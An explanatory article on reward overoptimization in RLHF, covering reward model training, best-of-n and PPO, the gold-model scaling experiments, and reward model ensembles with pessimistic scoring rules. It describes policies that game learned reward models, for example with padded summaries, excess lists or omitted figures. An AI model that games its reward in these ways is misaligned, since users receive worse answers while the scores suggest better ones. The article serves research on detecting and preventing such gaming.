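# Reward model ensembles and other proposed fixes for reward overoptimization

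## How optimizing against a learned reward goes wrong

Reward overoptimization occurs when developers tune a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality and, past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and many papers call it reward hacking. It arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Since 2023 researchers have tried to make the reward model harder to exploit, mostly by training several and combining either their scores (an ensemble) or their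 weights.

### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. The training data contain no such numbers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of several answers because they had found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute grades.

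The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links such choices to scores. The probability that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ is

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize −log P, averaged over the choices people made. A pair therefore adds a lot to this average if the model ranks it wrongly by a wide margin, and almost nothing if the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

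Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. This is harmless with one reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out that the lowest or median of several models' scores for the same answer is meaningless if each model's scores are shifted by a different constant. They added a small training term that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

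### Best-of-n, PPO and the KL divergence

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The policy's weights stay the same, but the answers that reach the user come from a different distribution. Researchers usually measure this change with the KL divergence, which is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the natural log of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. It is expressed in nats and is zero when the distribution hasn't changed.

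For best-of-n the figure follows from n alone. Rank all the answers that the policy might give by their score, and let u be the fraction that rank below a given answer. For a single random draw u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so

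KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, about 1.8 nats. With n = 12,500 it gives 9.43 − 1.00, about 8.4 nats. Each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers, which is why best-of-n never gets very far from its starting point. Coste, Anwar and colleagues stopped at 12,500 in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) because generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

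The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though papers had long treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, best-of-n can at most return the good one every time. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the same answer rarely appears twice among the n draws, as is usual for long free-form text.

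Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. In the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and many small updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a KL penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy it started as, and β is the weight of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL divergence. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the term keeps the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and keeps its answers near those the reward model saw in training. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the penalty corrects none of the reward model's errors. It also holds the policy back where moving away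 from π₀ would be a real improvement.

### The gold-model experiment

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, observed overoptimization with human judges. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying β to optimize more or less strongly against one reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people liked them less and less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. The overoptimized summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of unrelated posts used the same odd vocabulary, including the misspelling "postponees".

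Measuring the effect precisely takes far more human judgments than anyone wants to pay for, because the differences are small and fitting a curve requires many points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by replacing the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and most later work on the subject starts from their design. This model's score is called the gold reward and is treated as the truth by definition. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The score of a smaller model is the proxy reward. They then optimized a policy against the proxy reward and could measure the gold reward as often as they liked.

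The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it for a while, flattened and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the gold reward of the starting policy to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted these forms:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first and b how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so the form probably fails near the origin, as the paper acknowledges, but the alternatives tested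 fitted or extrapolated worse. The best-of-n form is better supported. It was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then correctly predicted the result of an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, and b changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for a given size. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one of 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only halted the policy sooner, much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

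The curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score had recovered to 0.55.

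The gold model is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues noted that reward models may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a person. They also noted that their design leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

### Distribution shift and label noise

A reward model learns from a fixed collection of answers, and optimization then steers the policy toward answers unlike them, a problem called distribution shift. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout the training data. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy optimized against it will write answers too long for that rule to hold. Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this kind. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred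 it only 62.6% of the time. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which reward models tend to give more extreme scores to unfamiliar answers, and those scores draw the policy even further from the training data. Collecting new labels during training helps, but it requires human labelers to be available throughout. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them. For Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained only on the original labels.

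The other source of error is label noise, which means that some preferences in the training data point the wrong way. Labelers get tired, misread responses, or fall back on superficial cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. Ramé and colleagues cite a 72.6% agreement rate between labelers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's assistant model of 2022. If two labelers err independently and equally often, that corresponds to an error rate of about 16% each. Using AI labels does not avoid the problem, since *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noisy preferences in common datasets regardless of the annotation source. Reward models tend to memorize the mistakes, and policies trained against them learn to exploit those mistakes. Coste and colleagues therefore flipped 25% of the labels in some of their experiments. This is a fairly harsh setting, since two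 labelers who each independently erred that often would agree only 62.5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues had no label noise, and the gold reward still eventually fell as optimization continued, so overoptimization does not require label noise. They also argued that random error in the scores, whatever its source, should not by itself make quality fall. If the proxy is the sum of the gold reward and an independent error, both normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, each point gained in proxy score brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They attributed the downturn mostly to distribution shift.

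The argument assumes normally distributed errors. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyzed best-of-n under other kinds of error, for true quality that has an upper limit. With independent normal errors, quality keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace errors, which are more often large, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, enormous overestimates are more common still, so the top-scoring answer among very many is the one with the largest overestimate, and expected quality falls back to that of a random answer. Even with normal errors, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random if the errors are largest for bad answers.

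Not every imperfect reward model produces this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no damage because it still ranks answers perfectly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise and fall an inevitable property of a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, a claim that is too strong if it covers every imperfect reward model. Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in real collections of answers to tasks with checkable solutions, scored by a range of learned reward models, and found few, all of them in code generation. Most of those collections held only 32 answers per prompt, though, and a curve that is rising at n = 32 may still fall by n = 10,000.

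### Why train several reward models

More training data reduces the problem, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that it helped but could not state a clean law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The pattern held a little less tightly when 33.6% of the labels were flipped. In the idealized theory behind the law, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power. A larger reward model also helps, but Coste and colleagues observe that it requires a larger pretrained language model to build on.

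Training a handful of reward models on existing data costs much less. Because the models share training data, they give similar scores to familiar answers, but their scores for unfamiliar answers depend partly on chance, such as the order in which each model saw the examples. If one model gives a strange answer a very high score and four others do not, the high score is probably that model's own mistake, and a policy rewarded on the five models' combined score gains less from it. Coste and colleagues tested this approach on language models with the gold-model method. It relies on the models making different errors, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the models share some errors.

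## Scoring an answer with several reward models

An ensemble produces several scores for each answer, but best-of-n and PPO both need a single number. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores R₁, …, R_k that k reward models give to the same answer:

- mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- worst-case scoring (WCO): the lowest of R₁, …, R_k
- variance-penalized scoring (UWO): R̄ − λ·V, where V = [(R₁ − R̄)² + … + (R_k − R̄)²]/k

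The abbreviations stand for worst-case optimization and uncertainty-weighted optimization, which are the paper's names for the methods. V is the variance of the scores, which is large when the reward models disagree, and λ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the final score.

Suppose that five reward models score two answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | WCO | UWO (λ = 0.5) |
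|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 3.8, 4.2, 3.9, −0.4 | 3.1 | −0.4 | 1.56 |

Four of the five models score B far above A, and B's mean score is also far higher. The remaining model gives B −0.4. WCO uses only this lowest score for B. Under UWO, the low score raises B's variance to 3.08, which lowers B's final score by 0.5 × 3.08 = 1.54 points. A therefore scores higher under both rules.

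WCO and UWO are right to choose A if four models overrate B, but wrong if the low score is the mistake. Both rules follow what reinforcement learning researchers call the pessimism principle, which *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) states as "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." Pessimism reduces overestimates but increases underestimates. That is usually a good trade here because optimization favors the highest scores, so an overestimated answer is likely to reach the user, while an underestimated one goes unused.

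WCO and UWO differ more when a single model's score is too high. If the five scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, the mean is 1, WCO gives 0, and UWO with λ = 0.5 gives −1. Raising one model's score increases the UWO score only until that model's score is 1/(2λ) above the mean, which here is one point, because the penalty then grows faster than the mean. If a policy exploits one model's error, the mean therefore rises by a fifth of the error, the WCO score doesn't rise, and the UWO score eventually falls.

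### Centering the scores

These comparisons require all five models' scores to have the same zero point, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't set one. Adding the same constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the training loss.

Adding 3 to both scores from the model that rated B low changes them to 5.0 for A and 2.6 for B, so that model still ranks A higher by 2.4 points. The mean score of each answer rises by 0.6, so the gap between the means stays the same. But WCO now gives A 1.9 and B 2.6, and UWO gives A 1.88 and B 3.54. Both rules now rank B higher, although none of the five models has changed its ranking. The variance of A's scores has risen from 0.004 to 1.44, even though A itself has not changed.

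One remedy is the extra training term that Eisenstein and colleagues used. Another is to subtract from each model's scores its average score over a fixed set of answers to the same prompt. Subtracting one overall average per model is not enough, because a model's constant can differ between prompts. Coste and colleagues don't describe a centering step. They trained their reward models from the same starting network on the same data, which may have kept the constants close together. Any remaining differences would have distorted WCO and UWO but not the ranking by the mean.

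### What Coste and colleagues found

Their experiment followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It came from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers then either kept these labels or flipped 25% of them. Each ensemble had five reward models, all trained on the full data and differing only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

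In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules beat the average single model, improving final gold reward by about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it (the paper's abstract says 70%). WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

The result without noise is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n without flipping labels, even with single reward models, so the ensemble had little to prevent. Percentage gains also depend on where the gold score has its zero. Win rates avoid that problem, and they are more modest. With noisy labels, the answer chosen by UWO had a higher gold score than a single model's choice on 58.2% of prompts, compared with 57.8% for the answer chosen by the mean. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters,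 the figures were 73.8% and 72.3%. Most of the best-of-n gain therefore came from using five models rather than one, and very little from pessimism.

Pessimism mattered more in PPO. With noisy labels and the smallest reward models, the policy trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on single models, while the policy trained with UWO won 59.0%. With the largest reward models, the mean won 56.2% and UWO 63.1%. These figures varied by about three points depending on which single model was the opponent. The mean may have done worse because optimizing it led the policy toward answers on which the reward models disagreed. Under noise, the variance of the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold as PPO optimized the mean, but only by about 20% under UWO, even with λ as low as 0.1.

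Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which significantly limited the policy's performance. When training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, the ensembles with the small penalty stayed close to their best results.

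Ensemble size and λ needed little tuning. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three and about as well as ensembles of five, and most reasonable values of λ worked. Choosing the most robust single model in advance would take less compute, but validation loss, a model's error on held-out comparisons, did not predict which model that would be. Overoptimization occurred with some lower-loss models but not with the one that had the highest loss.

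The experiment's main limitation is that the labels came from a model and their noise was random, whereas human mistakes often follow patterns. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly wrote that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. The UWO policy's answer was less repetitive, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown. A gold model of this size is a weak check on such facts. With human preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, and that taking the minimum score did worse than the other rules they tried.

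### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues chose their three rules because similar ones had worked elsewhere in machine learning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula but reports no experiments.

They treat the reward of an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. Now imagine an opponent who may replace p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p for doing so. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

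R = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }.

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each probability Q(r) to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. The result is

Q(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The opponent moves probability toward low rewards, and does so more strongly when β is small. It follows that log[Q(r)/p(r)] = −r/β − log C. Averaging this over Q and multiplying by β gives the cost of the change, −E_Q[r] − β·log C. When this is added to E_Q[r], the expected rewards cancel, leaving

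R = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, any change to p costs too much, so R approaches the mean. When β approaches zero, changes are free, the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score, and R becomes WCO. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

R = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

For a normal distribution every term after the second is zero. R is then exactly the UWO formula with λ = 1/(2β). For any other distribution UWO is an approximation, and answer B shows how far off it can be:

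| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula for B | UWO for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.00 | −3.06 |

At β = 1, the opponent puts 95% of the probability on the score of −0.4, and UWO's result is somewhat too high. At β = 0.25, where λ = 2, UWO gives −3.06, far below every member's score. The exact formula can never give a result below the lowest score, because no weighted average of the five scores is below it and the opponent's cost is never negative. This error can change which answer wins. Suppose all five models score a third answer at −2. Every model ranks B higher, but UWO with λ = 2 prefers the third answer because −2 is higher than −3.06.

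Hahami and colleagues propose using the same β here as in the KL penalty, which would remove the need to choose λ separately. But the PPO runs that worked in the experiments above used β = 0.01, which would make λ = 1/(2β) = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues favored. With λ = 50, UWO would score B at about −151. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights play different roles and need not be equal, but if they differ, someone still has to choose λ.

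Five scores also give a poor estimate of the variance. With k normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical relative error is √(2/(k − 1)), or about 71% for k = 5. Reducing it to 10% would require 201 reward models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the UWO form for small ensembles, because the later terms of the expansion are even harder to estimate and the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small.

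Uncertainty about the reward is not by itself a reason to lower an answer's score. The same paper also uses Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty, with no opponent, to derive the formula β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the score of a disputed answer. At β = 1, B scores 3.77, compared with a mean of 3.1. The case for lowering the score depends on expecting optimization to find and exploit the reward model's overestimates.

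### Other ways to be pessimistic

Training can also make a single reward model pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) continues training an ordinary reward model against best-of-n. At each step, the policy draws up to about 64 answers to a prompt, and the current reward model picks the one with the highest score. Training then lowers that score relative to the score of a reference answer. The objective keeps the ordinary preference loss, which discourages lowering scores that the human comparisons support.

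They tested the method on Reddit summaries with models of 1 billion parameters and a larger language model as judge. Without a KL penalty, PPO on the ordinary reward model produced summaries that beat human-written ones only 7.2% of the time. PPO on the pessimistic model won 40.8% of the time, even though the policy had moved 114 nats from its starting point. But the ordinary model with a KL penalty reached 40.2% at 9.2 nats, so pessimistic training made the KL penalty unnecessary on this task but did only slightly better. The advantage was clearer in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the average score was 98.3 against 91.8. These scores came from the same measure of sentiment that had produced the training labels.

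In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalize answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. The network's predictions are worse for unusual answers, so those answers lose more reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-512 was correct 81.1% of the time with the penalty and 71.5% without it.

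Ignoring the reward and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error did almost as well, at 80.3%. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, using only this penalty scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the penalty and reward combined and 1.7% for the reward model alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from preferring typical answers, including answers in the requested format. That helps when typical answers tend to be correct, but could hurt when the best answer is unusual.

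Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, keep the mean score but weight each answer's KL penalty by the variance of its scores instead of a constant β. This keeps the policy closer to its starting point where the reward models disagree. Using ten reward models and starting from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they trained 80 policies with this pessimistic penalty and 80 with an ordinary one. The average quality of the two groups, as judged by a larger reward model, did not differ significantly, but the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy was 5% with the variance-weighted penalty, compared with 29% with the ordinary one.

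Other methods apply pessimism to the policy's own training objective. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) proposes objectives of this kind and proves them robust to overoptimization. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of policies. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the quantity β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] acts as the reward. The method trains each policy on a separate part of the data, subtracts a baseline for each policy and prompt from the implied rewards, and uses the lowest result for each answer. Subtracting the baseline deals with the centering problem.

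A language model judge preferred the resulting answers to the initial model's answers 76.1% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two rival methods for preventing overoptimization reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Two or three policies were enough to stop the decline that ordinary DPO showed with further training. Adding more made the Mistral results worse because each policy had less training data.

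## Why the members of an ensemble make the same mistakes

Pessimistic rules such as WCO and UWO help only if the reward models disagree about the answers they overrate. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement predicts error poorly. They made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new scoring layer with random initial weights, and fine-tuned each on its own random half of the human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

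A good measure of uncertainty should help decide which comparisons to pay people to label, because a comparison on which the ensemble's members disagree should be more informative than one on which they agree. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and revealed the label only for the one with the most disagreement, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

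That might only mean that all the comparisons were about equally informative, so they also checked disagreement against error directly. They trained one reward model on the full data and treated its predictions as the truth for a new ensemble. The rank correlation between disagreement and error ranged from 0.25 with three reward models to 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. They thought, extrapolating from this trend, that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough.

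Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble members make the same mistakes because they start from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the network has already learned, but this also keeps the members similar to one another. They suggested pretraining several language models instead, but did not try it.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google ran that experiment. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text the network saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant,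 and summarizing news articles without factual errors. They trained the reward models for the first two tasks on human comparisons, and those for news summaries on pairs of texts labeled for whether one follows from the other.

On held-out data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they agreed with the human choice between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores differed more noticeably on summaries selected for high reward. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above a random summary on average. Other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network scored the pick 1.96 points above a random summary, and models from other pretraining runs scored it only 1.68 points above. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of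 64 in 43% of cases, and two from different runs did so in 26%.

Underspecification means that many different scoring rules fit the training comparisons equally well, so the data do not determine which one a network learns. If the better summaries in the data tend to be both more complete and slightly longer, a model that relies on completeness and one that relies on length will have similar accuracy on held-out pairs, but they will disagree about a long summary that leaves out the main point. Reinforcement learning made such disagreements more frequent as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs.

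Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five. The members of a fine-tune ensemble came from one pretraining run, and those of a pretrain ensemble from five. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, judged how often the best of 64 Reddit summaries beat a summary from the starting policy. For reward models of 3 billion parameters the win rates were:

| Rule | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
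|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Lowest score (WCO) | 86.8% | 88.3% |

A single reward model reached 85.3%. The choice of rule mattered less than the source of the members, since even the worst rule for the pretrain ensemble beat the best rule for the fine-tune ensemble. Pessimism helped only with the smallest reward models, and only slightly. With those models, the pretrain ensemble won 73.1% of the time when the rule subtracted the standard deviation and 72.1% with the plain mean.

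The researchers also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on the preference data, as a judge. It too rated both kinds of ensemble above single models. For best-of-n on assistant answers, however, the difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant.

Reinforcement learning put the reward models under more pressure. These are the average scores that the larger T5 model gave to assistant answers after training against reward models of 220 million parameters, with the ensembles using the mean:

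| KL penalty β | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretrain ensemble reached the highest score and declined the least when the penalty became too weak, but it still lost quality. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, scores from the T5 judge showed little or no decline, but win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can share their errors and so miss the decline in quality.

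### Failures that ensembling did not stop

Average scores do not show what the policies had learned to do, so Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the policies' answers. They compared policies trained on pretrain ensembles of the middle size, combined by the mean, with policies trained on the individual members.

About half of the optimized assistant's answers were lists. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so the human labels gave no evidence that lists were better. Training against three of the five individual reward models produced roughly the same share of lists as training against all five.

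Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. In this case, people had slightly favored longer summaries and more copying in the preference data. Optimization exaggerated this tendency, producing summaries far longer than the ones people had preferred.

News summaries changed in the opposite direction. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, whichever member of the ensemble they were trained against. Leaving out a figure avoids the risk of getting it wrong. On this task, ensembles improved only slightly on single models, and pretrain ensembles did about as well as fine-tune ensembles, probably because every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy.

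Eisenstein and colleagues explain these failures by looking at where the members of an ensemble tend to disagree. Earlier research had found that their disagreement measures uncertainty well near the boundary between the classes the ensemble has learned, but underestimates it for inputs far from the training data. Optimization can move the policy into regions where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

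A simple example shows why no rule for combining the scores can help there. Suppose that people prefer longer summaries up to 40 words and that the training data contain hardly any longer ones. Five reward models each learn to add about a point for every 20 words, with slopes of 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00. A 100-word summary is in truth no better than a 40-word one, but it scores far higher:

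| Summary | Five scores | Mean | WCO | UWO (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 2.00, 2.04, 1.96, 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 100 words | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The ensemble's lowest score rises with response length without limit. The variance grows with the square of the length, so the uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) score does start to fall, but only at 125,000 words.

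### What disagreement cannot measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the point mathematically. Write each reward model's error on an answer as c + u, where c is the part that all the models share and u is the model's own part. If these parts are independent and average zero, then for k reward models

- variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k
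- average variance between the members' scores = Var(u)·(k − 1)/k

Adding reward models to the ensemble shrinks only the second term of the first formula. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 1, the variance of the error is 2 for a single model, 1.2 for the mean of five, and 1.01 for the mean of a hundred. The shared error c doesn't appear in the second formula, so the models disagree by the same amount whether c is large or zero.

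The scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Five models might each give an answer a score of about 5 because it is excellent, or because it is mediocre and they all overrate it by three points. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or the result of a program that checks the answer.

In Afrin and Shihab's measurements with small answer-writing models, averaging four reward models reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. The 1.5 figure may be too low because they measured error against another learned judge, and they prove that random errors in such a judge look exactly like errors that all the reward models share.

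Some of the shared error comes from pretraining, as Gleave and Irving suspected. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using each to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Llama version's top answer was a variant of "Freedom", and the Gemma version's was a variant of "Love".

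Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any reward training. It also persisted when they trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. If all the members of an ensemble start from Llama, they will therefore tend to share Llama's biases, even if they are fine-tuned with different seeds.

This also suggests that the pretrain ensembles at Google were less varied than they could have been. Their members had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same web text. Mixing model families might make the members' errors overlap less, though it would not remove a bias that comes from the preference labels.

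### Why the verdict differs from Coste and colleagues'

Coste and colleagues stopped overoptimization in PPO using only fine-tune ensembles and a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues later used a more varied kind of ensemble but reached a less favorable conclusion. Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the disagreement.

Human labels differ from the random flips that Coste and colleagues used because they contain consistent biases, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, which every ensemble member trained on them can learn. Random flips are as likely to favor a short answer as a long one, so they add no consistent bias.

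The two groups also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues tracked KL divergence and gold reward during a training run. At any given divergence, a policy partway through training may not yet have found the answers that the reward model scores highest, so the reward model's weaknesses can stay hidden. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of β, roughly until it stopped improving.

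Finally, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for specific failures, such as a sharp increase in lists. A judge biased toward lists would have scored that increase as an improvement, and a gold model can have similar biases.

### Other measures of uncertainty

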